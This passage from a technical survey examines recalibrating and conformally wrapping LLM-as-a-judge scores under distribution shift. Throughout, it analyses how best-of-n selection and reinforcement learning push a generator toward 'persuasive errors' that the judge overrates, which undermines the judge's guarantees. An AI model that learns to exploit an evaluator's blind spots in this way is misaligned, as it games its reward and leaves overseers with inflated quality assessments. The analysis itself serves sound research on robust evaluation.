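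### What accuracy and unlabelled outputs can reveal

A developer who suspects that the generator has changed might label some new outputs and compare their accuracy with that of the calibration set. Afrin and Shihab prove that this comparison cannot show whether the map still works, because the same accuracy gap can occur with a calibration error of 0 or 1/2.

Their proof uses a judge that gives scores of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, with g(s) = s. On the calibration distribution, outputs with score 1/4 are correct a quarter of the time and outputs with score 3/4 three quarters of the time. The map is perfectly calibrated and accuracy is 1/2. Now compare two possible new distributions:

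- In the first, nothing changes. Accuracy is 1/2 and the calibration error is 0.
- In the second, the scores are equally common as before but the frequencies are swapped, so outputs with score 1/4 are correct three quarters of the time and outputs with score 3/4 a quarter of the time. Accuracy is again 1/2, but the map is off by 1/2 at both scores, so the calibration error is 1/2.

In both cases the accuracy gap is zero and the distribution of scores is the same. The swap doesn't require any change in q. If each band contains both right and wrong answers, a generator can produce the swap by changing their proportions.

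Labels can still expose a failure when the errors are mostly in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab also show that the calibration error is at least the absolute difference between accuracy and the average corrected score. A small difference proves little because overrating and underrating can cancel in the averages. In the example with persuasive errors, all the error in the band is in one direction, so the calibration error there equals the difference between 0.87 and 0.31.

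Unlabelled outputs are easier to obtain, but recalibrating with them has more severe limits. Afrin and Shihab's second result is that no procedure using labelled old data and unlabelled new data can guarantee a calibration error below 1/4 without some assumption about how the new labels depend on the outputs.

Suppose every new output is identical and gets the same score, and that it is correct with probability 1/4 in one possible world and 3/4 in another. The old labelled data and the new unlabelled data are the same in both worlds, so the procedure must return the same value v in both. Its error is |v − 1/4| in the first world and |v − 3/4| in the second. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4.

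The bound is worse with an answer key, because the new output could be certainly wrong in one world and certainly right in the other. The same argument then gives an error of at least 1/2. A fixed q does not help if the old generator never produced this output, because the old labels contain no information about q at that point.

Under covariate shift, a developer can refit the map without new labels if the old generator produced every kind of output that the new one does. The developer weights each old labelled output x by w(x) = P₁(x)/P₀(x), the factor by which it has become more common. The average weighted loss over the old distribution then equals the expected loss on the new one. Pampari and Ermon proposed this weighting for calibration, and Afrin and Shihab proved the equality for judges.

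The weights must depend on the output itself, because weights computed from scores alone would be the same for every output in a band and would leave the band's value at 0.87. In the two-kind example, the correct weights within the band are 8 for persuasive errors and 0.22 for sound solutions. The persuasive errors are a tenth of the labels but carry 80% of the weight, so 1,000 labels in the band give about as much precision as 155 equally weighted ones. Finding these weights requires something that distinguishes persuasive errors from sound solutions, which the judge's score does not do.

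### When the map carries over

The same weights give an exact expression for how far the true share in a band moves:

E₁[Y | S = s] − E₀[Y | S = s] = Cov₀(w, q | S = s) / E₀[w | S = s].

The subscripts show which distribution each average uses. The covariance is negative when the outputs that became more common are less likely to be correct than others with the same score. If the covariance is zero, the map transfers perfectly, however much the generator has changed.

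The result is zero if q is constant within each band, because the score then contains everything relevant about correctness and the mix doesn't matter. With an answer key, this would require every band to be entirely right or entirely wrong, which no imperfect judge achieves. But it is enough for the judge's errors to be spread uniformly over the kinds of output the generator can learn to favour, which is a weaker condition. Dong and colleagues give a simple case in which the score and q depend only on |x|. The inputs x = −1 and x = 1 have the same score and the same q, so moving weight from one to the other changes nothing.

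The covariance can also stay small because the generator doesn't find the bad region. Raising persuasive errors from 10% to 80% of a band multiplies their odds by 36. If a KL penalty or a short training run limits the increase to a doubling of the odds, persuasive errors reach 18% and the true share falls from 0.87 to 0.80. Agnihotri and Kapoor may have observed such a case. They checked all 25,600 answers from each training run against the key, and the gap between reward and accuracy stayed flat. Answers grew longer without earning more reward. This is good evidence that their generator didn't exploit the judge in 100 steps, but the judge may still have exploitable errors that a longer search would find.

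Gui and colleagues found few cases in which selecting from more candidates lowered accuracy. In public pools of 32 responses per prompt, all the failures were in code generation. They also proved that no finite pool can rule out a decline in larger searches, because a fault in the top 0.1% of scores is almost invisible until the number of candidates approaches 1,000.

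## Conformal wrappers and what selection does to their coverage

A recalibration map returns a single number, and most maps have no finite-sample guarantee. Conformal prediction instead puts an interval around the judge's score and guarantees how often that interval contains the label. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the guarantee holds for any distribution and any judge, although a bad judge's intervals will be wide.

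### Split conformal prediction for a 1-to-5 judge

Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5, with fractions allowed, and the label Y is a human rating on the same scale. A developer wants intervals that contain the human rating at least 90% of the time, so the permitted miss rate α is 0.1. Split conformal prediction has three steps:

1. Collect m labelled answers that played no part in the judge's training, and compute the residual |S − Y| for each.
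2. Sort the residuals and take the k-th smallest, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it r.
3. Give each new answer with score S the interval from S − r to S + r, cut off at 1 and 5.

With 20 labelled answers, k is 19. If the 19th smallest residual is 1.2, a new answer with a score of 3.6 gets the interval from 2.4 to 4.8.

The proof only requires counting ranks. Under exchangeability, the new answer's residual is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks when placed among the 20 old ones, ignoring ties. The interval contains the human rating exactly when the new residual is at most r, meaning it is among the 19 smallest of the 21, which has probability 19/21, or 90.5%. The rank formula uses m + 1 instead of m because the ordinary 90th percentile, the 18th residual, would give coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%.

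*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows that coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). If k is larger than m, the procedure sets r to infinity, so the interval spans the whole scale. A useful interval therefore needs at least 9 labels for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over calibration sets and new answers. Coverage can be lower for a particular calibration set. With 100 labels, actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

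Averaging over answers can hide much larger differences in coverage. Suppose 90% of answers are ordinary and 10% are persuasive errors. If the intervals contain the true rating for 98% of the ordinary answers and 18% of the persuasive errors, marginal coverage is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90, which is the guaranteed level.

Conditional coverage requires the same rate for every input x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α,

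where C(X) is the interval. This property would survive both selection and training, because it would hold for whichever outputs the generator went on to produce. But Tibshirani and colleagues call it far too strong to demand for every distribution. Most answers occur only once, and labels on other answers can't rule out that the judge badly misrates this one. A method that assumes nothing about the distribution would have to return very wide intervals almost everywhere. Weaker versions ask for coverage within chosen groups of inputs, or under chosen changes in their frequency.

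### How wide the intervals are

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods with three judges: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their data included 1,600 summaries, each with human ratings for four qualities, and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers. Seven of the methods use the judge's log-probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 to predict a human rating or range, so the interval's width can vary between answers. They set target coverage at 90%, used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

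*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) extends this approach by combining the same three judges. It builds an interval for each judge and takes a weighted average of the endpoints, with more weight on judges that have agreed with the others in the past. Averaging endpoints doesn't preserve coverage, so Liu then measures how far human ratings fall outside the combined interval on a separate calibration set and widens the interval by the 90% quantile of those distances. Of the data, 40% is used for the individual judges, 10% for this last step and 50% for testing.

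The table gives the average interval width and coverage for two of the methods, on a rating scale from 1 to 5, which is 4 points wide. R2CCP, which treats the rating as a choice among bins, tends to give narrow intervals. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which predicts a lower and an upper limit and then adjusts both, tends to give wide ones.

| Human rating | R2CCP, one judge | R2CCP, three judges | CQR, one judge | CQR, three judges |
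|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary consistency | 0.61–0.69 (90.4–90.9%) | 0.66 (90.7%) | 0.98–1.16 (93.1–94.2%) | 1.09 (93.7%) |
| Summary fluency | 0.89–0.95 (89.4–90.2%) | 0.92 (90.0%) | 1.31–1.44 (92.9–93.7%) | 1.40 (93.3%) |
| Summary relevance | 1.97–2.00 (89.7–90.5%) | 1.98 (90.0%) | 2.09–2.13 (90.9–91.3%) | 2.11 (91.1%) |
| Summary coherence | 2.30–2.62 (89.5–90.1%) | 2.44 (89.8%) | 2.67–2.87 (92.3–93.2%) | 2.75 (92.6%) |
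| GSM8K solution quality | 1.88–2.15 (85.1–86.7%) | 1.97 (85.9%) | 3.35–3.53 (95.3–95.7%) | 3.42 (95.5%) |

For coherence, even the narrower intervals span more than half the scale. For GSM8K solutions, CQR reaches its target coverage by using intervals that exclude almost no scores, while R2CCP's intervals are half as wide but miss the target.

Some coverage figures are lower than the theorem allows. Another method, CHR, covered only 69% to 82% of ratings on the reasoning sets. Sheng and colleagues suggest that these sets were too small for good calibration. But when labels are scarce, a valid conformal method produces wider intervals and still covers at least 90% of ratings on average. Chance is also unlikely to explain the shortfall, because an average over 30 such splits should be accurate to about one percentage point. Some step in the procedure probably broke the theorem's conditions,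 for instance by using the same labels to fit a predictor and to calibrate it. Numerical error in the endpoints may also contribute, since moving endpoints to the nearest possible rating raised one method's coverage from 86.0% to 95.5% on one dataset.

Liu's results have the same problem. The final calibration step should restore 90% coverage however bad the individual intervals are, yet with CHR the combined intervals covered only 71% to 79% on the reasoning sets. Liu describes this step with an uncorrected quantile but uses a corrected one in the proof. With about 20 labels, using the uncorrected quantile would lower coverage only to 85.7%. Liu argues that combining judges is more robust because it avoids the lowest single-judge coverage. But the combined figures are close to the average of the three judges' figures, which would also avoid the lowest value, so they are weak evidence that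 combining judges adds anything beyond averaging.

The midpoint of the interval also works as a corrected score. For fluency, it cut GPT-4o mini's mean squared error against human ratings from 3.91 to 0.44. The rank correlation rose only from 0.22 to 0.34, so the judge still ordered the summaries poorly.

Sheng and colleagues propose using interval width as a guide to trust, with less manual review for answers whose intervals are narrow. Marginal coverage doesn't justify this, because those answers may have lower coverage than the rest.

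All these tests split one dataset at random, which makes the calibration and test answers exchangeable. *SCOPE* (2026) tests what happens when they come from different benchmarks. It uses a conformal threshold to accept or withhold a judge's verdict on which of two answers is better, with a target error rate of 0.10 among accepted verdicts. Calibrating on an easier benchmark and testing on a harder one raised the error rate to as much as 0.20. Calibrating on the harder benchmark and testing on the easier one gave error rates between 0.035 and 0.067.

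### What best-of-n can do to coverage

Selection can do much more damage than a change of benchmark. Suppose the generator writes n independent drafts for a problem, and the conformal interval misses the true rating for a share α of ordinary drafts. The chance that all n intervals contain their ratings is (1 − α)ⁿ. The selected draft can be a miss only if at least one of the n drafts is, so

P(the selected draft's interval misses) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

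For α = 0.05 and n = 32, the bound is 0.81. An interval with 95% coverage on ordinary drafts may have only 19% coverage on selected ones.

Selection reaches the bound if the miss rate is the same for every problem and the judge ranks every miss above every other draft. The judge would rank drafts this way if every miss were a persuasive error that it rated 5 and humans rated 2, and it rated no other answer above 4.8. Best-of-32 would then return a persuasive error whenever the 32 drafts included one.

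Other patterns of error are much less harmful. If the judge misrates every draft of 5% of problems and no draft of the others, the miss rate stays at 5% for any n. Misses that the judge underrates are seldom selected. If they make up half of all misses and are never selected, the bound falls to 1 − 0.975³², or 0.56. The marginal guarantee is the same in all these cases, so a developer can't use it to determine which one applies.

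Dependence between drafts can also raise the chance that a problem has at least one miss. A system that deliberately varies its drafts might spread the misses across more problems. The chance of at least one miss is then bounded by nα or 1, whichever is smaller, and for 32 drafts at 5% the bound is 1.

A developer who wants at most 5% misses after selection, even in the worst case with independent drafts, has to calibrate at a stricter level α′ = 1 − 0.95^(1/n):

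| Drafts per problem | Worst-case miss rate at α = 0.05 | α′ needed for 5% | Fewest labels for a finite r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.013 | 78 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.0064 | 156 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.0032 | 312 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.0016 | 624 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 1,950 |

With 624 labels, r is the largest residual in the calibration set. If the judge gave a 5 to just one answer that deserved a 1, r is 4 and every interval spans the full scale. The procedure needs 1,248 labels before it can exclude the largest residual. At a 90% target, the CQR intervals for GSM8K already spanned about 85% of the scale, so they have little room to widen.

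As with recalibration maps, calibrating on labelled winners avoids this problem. Best-of-n makes any draft at most n times as common, but reinforcement learning has no comparable limit. If training makes one output the generator's usual answer and the intervals miss that output's true rating, coverage can fall to zero unless the developer keeps collecting labels and updating the intervals.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

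Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction to repair coverage using old labels. Like the reweighted refit of a recalibration map, it assumes covariate shift and relies on the density ratio w(x) = P₁(x)/P₀(x) for its weights.

For a new output x, calibration case i receives the share

w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(X_m) + w(x)]

of the total weight. The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite residual that stands in for the new output's unknown one. The procedure sorts the residuals and takes the smallest one at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − α. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

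The proof treats the calibration cases and the new one as a single set, without identifying which is new. The only change is to the probability that each case is the new one. This probability is equal for all cases under exchangeability, but under covariate shift it is proportional to w, because outputs that have become more common are more likely to have come from the new distribution. The weighted quantile uses these probabilities, so coverage is again at least 1 − α.

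Tibshirani and colleagues tested conformal intervals under shifted inputs using 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five input variables and a 90% coverage target. They created a shifted test set by sampling some inputs more often than others, and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the original test cases but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Using the true weights raised coverage on the shifted cases to 90.8%, and using weights estimated from unlabelled inputs raised it to 91.0%. Weighting also made coverage vary more between splits, because a few heavily weighted cases dominated the quantile.

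A developer can work out the weights for best-of-n without modelling the text. If a share u of the generator's drafts for a problem score lower than a given draft, selection makes that draft n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as common, ignoring ties. With n = 32, the factor is almost 0 for a median draft, 1.2 at the 90th percentile and 32 at the top. The developer can estimate u by drawing extra unlabelled drafts for each calibration problem. The resulting intervals reflect the judge's errors on high-scoring drafts, so they may be much narrower than the worst-case ones. But 97% of the weight falls on the top tenth of drafts, so 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 62 equally weighted ones.

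After training, the ratio is usually unknown. The standard way to estimate it is to train a classifier to distinguish old outputs from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier assigns probability p to an output being new, the estimated ratio for that output is p/(1 − p).

This can fail in two ways. The first is a lack of overlap. If the old generator never produced a certain kind of output, the ratio there is infinite. Even a large finite ratio can make the interval useless. With 500 calibration cases whose weights average 1 and a 90% target, the interval covers the whole scale for any output that has become more than about 56 times as common. Estimating the ratio can also hide the problem. In about 2% of cases in the aerofoil experiment, one type of classifier assigned probability 1 to an input being new, which implied an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues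 capped its probabilities at 0.99, but a cap doesn't show how the judge behaves on such outputs.

The second is a bad estimate of the ratio. Suppose persuasive errors, with residuals of 3, grow from 5% to 40% of outputs, while all other residuals are at most 0.5. The correct weight for persuasive errors is 8, which gives them 40% of the total weight and widens a 90% interval to cover them. If the classifier estimates a weight of 1.5, they get less than 8% of the total. The interval then stays too narrow to cover them, and coverage falls to at most 60%. More generally, *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) bounds the deviation from the target coverage by the error in the estimated ratio plus a finite-sample term.

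### Density ratios for text

Estimating the ratio gets harder as the number of input variables d grows. For one common estimator, *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves that with N samples and three or more variables, the error shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/d). Ignoring the logarithm, halving that bound with ten variables takes about 1,000 times as much data. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of variables or more.

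Texts from different generators also differ in many ways unrelated to the judge's errors. A classifier may distinguish a new generator from the old one by its punctuation or common phrases and assign extreme weights, even if the judge is equally accurate on both.

*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) attributes the failure of existing methods on text to this kind of information overload. Its method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), converts each input into a structured state Z, intended to capture what explains the judge's errors. It then estimates the density ratio and applies weighted conformal prediction to Z instead of the full text. In tests where the evaluated model, the response policy or the topic changed, RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that of the other calibration methods.

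Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) adapt RoWCI to reinforcement learning in *Range-GRPO* and spell out its assumptions: the state takes only a few values, the old generator produces every state that the new one does, and the distribution of labels within each state stays approximately the same. They keep the labelled calibration cases from the initial generator and re-estimate the weights at each training step from new unlabelled outputs.

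Weighting depends mostly on the stability assumption, which holds almost automatically for the full text but is much less secure for a summary of it. If Z contains only the judge's score, for example, weighting can't separate sound solutions from persuasive errors. If Z also recorded whether a calculator confirmed the last sum, it would separate the two in the problem about Randy's pictures, but would miss errors in the setup of a problem. Adding more detail to Z makes the stability assumption more plausible, but weakens the overlap and makes the ratio harder to estimate.

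Training pushes a strategically adapting generator towards violating this assumption, because it rewards any output that keeps a favourable state while its true quality falls. Changes of model, policy or topic don't necessarily favour such outputs, so RoWCI's results under those changes are only limited evidence about strategic shift.

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the ratio separately. They learn a threshold on the residual that can vary with the input, using the identity E₀[w(X)h(X)] = E₁[h(X)], which holds for any function h with a finite average. The right-hand side is an average over new unlabelled inputs, so the fitting doesn't need the ratio. Their method did better than existing ones on high-dimensional crime statistics and cell images. It still assumes covariate shift, and its guarantee is exact in the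 limit of unlimited data only if the family of threshold functions contains the true ratio.

Even a perfectly known ratio may not be enough when the generator adapts to the wrapper. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard weighted conformal prediction requires a new distribution that does not depend on the calibration data. If a developer rewards the generator with the lower end of the conformal interval, the calibration labels influence the reward and therefore what the generator learns to write. The paper calls this "feedback covariate shift", and valid weights have to account for how the new distribution would change if the new case swapped places with a calibration case.

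## Guarantees for a whole family of distribution shifts

Weighted conformal prediction restores coverage for one new distribution, after the developer has seen some of its outputs. A developer can also name a family of possible shifts in advance and fit a correction that holds for all of them. One way is to calibrate using features of the input as well as the score, so that the correction holds for every reweighting of the outputs that can be expressed with those features. The other is to set a maximum distance from the calibration distribution and correct for the worst shift within it.

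### Calibration against a class of weights

Ordinary calibration requires the error Y − p(X) to average zero among outputs with the same corrected probability p(X). Multicalibration requires this under many weightings at once. Let C be a class of functions c(x) of the whole input. The map p is multicalibrated against C if, for every c in C and every value v that p takes,

E₀[c(X)(Y − p(X)) | p(X) = v] = 0.

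If c is 1 inside some group of outputs and 0 outside it, this means p is calibrated within the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect groups of people from miscalibrated predictions about, for example, loan repayment. They allow a small tolerance and prove that for any collection of large groups there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

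A simple procedure for fitting one starts from any map and looks for a group and a score band where the average error exceeds the tolerance. It shifts the map there by that average and searches again. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of outputs affected times the square of the shift, so the search must end.

Multicalibration matters for distribution shift because the density ratio w(x) = P₁(x)/P₀(x) is itself a weighting. If w belongs to C and q stays fixed, then

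E₁[(Y − p(X)) · 1{p(X) = v}] = E₀[w(X)(Y − p(X)) · 1{p(X) = v}] = 0,

where 1{p(X) = v} is 1 for outputs with corrected probability v and 0 for others. The map is therefore still calibrated under P₁. The condition is linear in c, so a map calibrated against a short list of functions is also calibrated against all their combinations. If the list consists of groups, the guarantee covers any change in their proportions. In practice the condition holds only approximately, and a group that becomes eight times as common contributes eight times as much leftover error.

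*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) applied this to estimating averages in new populations. The method fits one predictor to source data alone, and the predictor's average prediction has little bias on any target whose density ratio lies in the class. *HappyMap* (2023) notes that multi-accuracy is enough for this, a weaker property that drops the condition on p(X) and requires only E₀[c(X)(Y − p(X))] = 0. A developer who averages scores to estimate a generator's accuracy therefore needs only multi-accuracy, but one who applies a threshold needs multicalibration.

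If w lies outside the class, the bias of the average is at most E₀|w(X) − c(X)| for the closest c in the class, because |Y − p(X)| never exceeds 1. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), Kim and colleagues and later researchers found in experiments that multicalibrated predictors did as well as explicit reweighting under covariate shift, and often better.

### A feature that repairs the band, and an error it misses

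In the earlier score band that mixes sound solutions and persuasive errors, a map fitted on the score alone gives every output 0.87. If an automatic arithmetic check flags exactly the persuasive errors, calibrating separately within the flagged and unflagged groups lowers the flagged outputs to 0.15 and raises the others to 0.95. The Brier score in the band falls by 0.058. If persuasive errors then grow to 80% of the band, both values stay correct, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts the sound solutions and rejects the errors.

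Now suppose that 4% of the unflagged outputs misread the problem but contain no arithmetic errors. All of these are wrong, and about 99% of the other unflagged outputs are correct, which gives the 95% in the calibration data. If the generator changes so that misreadings make up 60% of the unflagged outputs, only 40% of that group is correct, but the map still gives 0.95. The density ratio within the group is 15 for misreadings and 0.42 for the rest, and no function of the score and the arithmetic check can represent that difference.

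Training against the repaired map would also favour misreadings over arithmetic errors, which the map now catches. Under the score-only map, sound solutions, arithmetic errors and misreadings all earned 0.87. Under the repaired map, sound solutions and misreadings earn 0.95, while arithmetic errors earn 0.15. With a KL penalty of γ = 0.1, the ideal solution of the training objective makes both sound solutions and misreadings e⁸, or about 3,000, times more frequent relative to arithmetic errors. The repair may still be worthwhile because it favours sound solutions too, but a developer can't assume that a feature that separated the old generator's errors from its sound solutions will do the same for the new generator.

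### Conformal intervals with conditional guarantees

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, do the same for coverage. They start from the fact that an interval C(X) has coverage of exactly 1 − α for every input if and only if

E₀[f(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f. Because full conditional coverage is out of reach, they require this only for a chosen class of functions. A class that contains only constants gives back marginal coverage.

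For the 1-to-5 judge, the method replaces the single residual limit r with a limit r(x) that depends on d features:

r(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x).

The method chooses the coefficients by quantile regression. With a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 for each point by which a residual exceeds r(x) and 0.1 for each point by which it falls below. If the only feature is a constant, the fitted r(x) is the 90th percentile of the residuals, as in split conformal prediction. The fit includes the new output with a hypothetical rating, and the interval keeps every rating whose residual is no larger than the resulting limit.

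At the minimum, no small change to r(x) within the class can lower the loss. If we ignore residuals that equal the limit exactly, misses therefore make up a fraction α of the total weight under every weighting f in the class. The new output is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so its weighted miss rate is also α. Coverage is then at least 1 − α under every covariate shift whose density ratio is proportional to a non-negative function in the class.

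In an earlier example, 90% intervals covered 98% of ordinary answers and 18% of persuasive errors. If persuasive errors grew from 10% to 80% of outputs, overall coverage would fall to 34%. With a feature for each group, coverage is at least 90% in both, so overall coverage stays at 90% or more whatever the proportions. For continuous residuals, coverage in a group exceeds 90% by at most d/((m + 1)·P₀(group)), which is 0.02 with m = 1,000 labels, d = 2 groups and a group share of 10%.

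Including the new output in the fit is essential. Ordinary quantile regression leaves it out, and in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues its coverage fell noticeably below target with one feature for every 10 or 20 labels. Their method stayed on target. But with more features than labels, the regression can pass through every residual, and the interval then spans the whole scale. For richer classes, they add a penalty on complexity, which gives up exact coverage but provides an estimate of the coverage under any shift the developer specifies.

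*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to weights that depend on the label as well as the input, so it doesn't need q to stay fixed. A developer could ask for 90% coverage among unflagged answers that humans rate below 3, however common these become. The intervals might then cover the misreadings without a feature that detects them. But the human rating is unknown when the developer builds the interval, so sound answers with high scores would also need intervals that reach down to low ratings.

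*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that developers rarely know the right class in advance, and that the larger prediction sets may be less useful. The first objection doesn't apply to best-of-n. The density ratio for best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of drafts for the same problem that score lower, so a class built from 1, u, u³, u⁷, u¹⁵ and u³¹ contains the exact ratios for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If u is known accurately, one calibration set is enough to guarantee coverage for all six values of n, and the developer needn't know how the judge errs. The limit on overshoot is loose for n = 32, at 0.19 with 1,000 labels and 0.02 with 10,000.

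### The worst case within a divergence ball

A developer who can't name the features might still be willing to bound the size of the shift. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta et al., 2020) guarantees coverage for every distribution within a distance ρ of the calibration distribution. The distance is an f-divergence, an average of the form E₀[f(w)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Setting f(w) = w log w gives the KL divergence, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The set of distributions within ρ of the calibration distribution is called a divergence ball.

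Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks hard for text, but two facts make it easy. Processing data can't increase an f-divergence, so if the outputs and labels have shifted by at most ρ, so have the judge's residuals. And for coverage, only the probability of a miss matters. The problem reduces to finding how far a miss rate b under P₀ can rise. For the KL divergence, the highest rate a satisfies

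a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = ρ.

To guarantee a miss rate of at most α after the shift, the developer finds the b for which a = α and uses the (1 − b) quantile of the calibration residuals, with a small finite-sample adjustment. The guarantee holds even if q changes along with the inputs, and it doesn't require a density ratio.

Cauchois and colleagues tested this on new versions of two image datasets, which other researchers had collected by repeating the original procedures. Split conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust sets covered more without being much larger. To choose ρ, Cauchois and colleagues searched the calibration data for the worst-covered regions above a minimum size and made the ball large enough to restore coverage there. In a synthetic experiment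 the minimum was a third of the data, and restricting the data to a region of at least that size makes an output at most three times as common.

Best-of-32 selection can make an output 32 times as common. Its KL divergence from ordinary drafts is ln 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Among distributions within that divergence of the original, a 5% miss rate can rise to 92%. The table shows what it takes to protect a 95% target under three measures of distance, including total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event.

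| Measure | Distance of best-of-32 | A 5% miss rate can reach | Initial miss rate needed to guarantee 5% | Fewest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.5 nats | 0.92 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | over 10²³ |
| Chi-squared divergence | 15.3 | 0.90 | 0.00016 | about 6,100 |
| Total variation | 0.87 | 0.92 | none is low enough | none is enough |

With any realistic calibration set, the KL and total-variation intervals span the whole scale. The exact best-of-n bound needs only 624 labels for the same target. The KL ball needs so many more because it limits the average logarithm of the density ratio rather than the ratio itself, so it includes shifts that make a rare miss many billions of times as common. Chi-squared divergence penalises large ratios more heavily, so it does better here.

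KL balls are practical only for small shifts. With 1,000 labels and a 90% target, the largest usable radius is about 0.37 nats. Best-of-2, with a divergence of 0.19, fits within that radius, but best-of-3, at 0.43, does not. The image results are therefore weak evidence about strategic shift. In tests on tabular data, Cauchois and colleagues used a chi-squared radius of 0.01, less than a thousandth of what best-of-32 would require.

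Ai and Ren (2024) argue in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* that a single ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels can be too conservative. They reweight the calibration cases to correct for the change in inputs, and use a ball only for the change in labels given the input. For a judge, this could relax the assumption that labels keep the same distribution within each state of a summary Z. But the ball must still be large enough to contain the actual change in labels. In the misreading example, the share of correct answers in the unflagged group fell from 95% to 40%, a divergence of about 1.1 nats, which is three times the largest usable radius above.

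### Lévy-Prokhorov balls

An f-divergence such as KL is infinite if the new generator writes anything that the old one had no chance of writing. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a distance without this restriction. Their ball has two parameters, and applied to the judge's residuals it allows every residual to move by up to ε and a further fraction ρ of them to move anywhere. The worst-case limit has a simple form:

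r = Quantile(1 − α + ρ) + ε.

For instance, with α = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.3, the developer takes the 95th percentile of the calibration residuals and adds 0.3. This would suit a generator that learns to open every answer with flattery that raises its score by up to 0.3 points, as long as no more than 5% of its answers change in some other way. The finite-sample version needs at least 39 labels at these settings.

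The method fails once ρ, the fraction of the distribution that can move anywhere, reaches α, the permitted miss rate, because the moved fraction could then account for every permitted miss. For example, if persuasive errors grow from 5% to 40% of outputs, 35% of the distribution has moved. A 90% interval permits only 10% misses, so it must span the whole scale.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. At 90% coverage, the prediction sets contained about 7 of 182 possible classes, with ρ no higher than 0.02. They measured coverage on labelled images from the new locations across a range of parameters, and the figure of 7 comes from the settings that reached 90%. A developer without such labels would have to guess the parameters, and they leave automatic estimation to future work.

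### Labels, width and foresight

The feature-based approach needs enough labels in every group whose share of outputs might grow. With two groups and 1,000 labels, a group that makes up 1% of outputs can have coverage up to 20 percentage points above target, and reducing this to 2 points takes about 10,000 labels. Targeting rare groups for labelling can lower that number. The ball-based approach doesn't need labels from particular groups, but it depends on the extreme upper tail of the residuals, where even large calibration sets have few cases.

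Features give narrower intervals than a ball when they identify the right errors. In the earlier case, persuasive errors are 5% of outputs and have residuals of 3, while the other outputs have residuals of at most 0.5. A feature that separates the two groups gives ordinary answers intervals of ±0.5 or less and persuasive errors intervals of ±3. A ball adjusts a single limit for all outputs, so every answer gets ±3 once the ball requires a level well above 95%.

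With features, the designer must foresee which kinds of output could become more common, whereas a ball requires only a limit on the size of the change. For KL divergence, a developer who trains the generator can monitor that size without labels, by comparing the log-probabilities that the old and new models assign to new outputs, and could stop training before the new distribution leaves the ball. But 0.37 nats over a 200-token answer is less than 0.002 nats per token, which leaves little room to improve the generator. A feature class permits much larger changes, but the developer can't tell from unlabelled outputs whether the judge's errors have moved outside it.

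## Guarantees that model the generator's response

Guarantees based on feature classes or divergence balls don't model why the inputs shift. The generator changes because it is rewarded for a higher corrected score, so the change depends on the recalibration map that the judge's owner publishes. Recalibration is then a game in which the owner publishes a map and the generator responds. An owner who can predict the response can choose a map that remains correct after the generator responds.

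### Publishing a rule and anticipating the response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) formalised this game for classifiers. Its opening example is a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict which applicants will do well, which stops working when parents start buying books that nobody reads. One player, Jury, publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. The other, Contestant, replaces the input x with whichever y maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where c is a cost function that both players know. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if reaching an accepted one costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict on the altered input matches the true label of the original.

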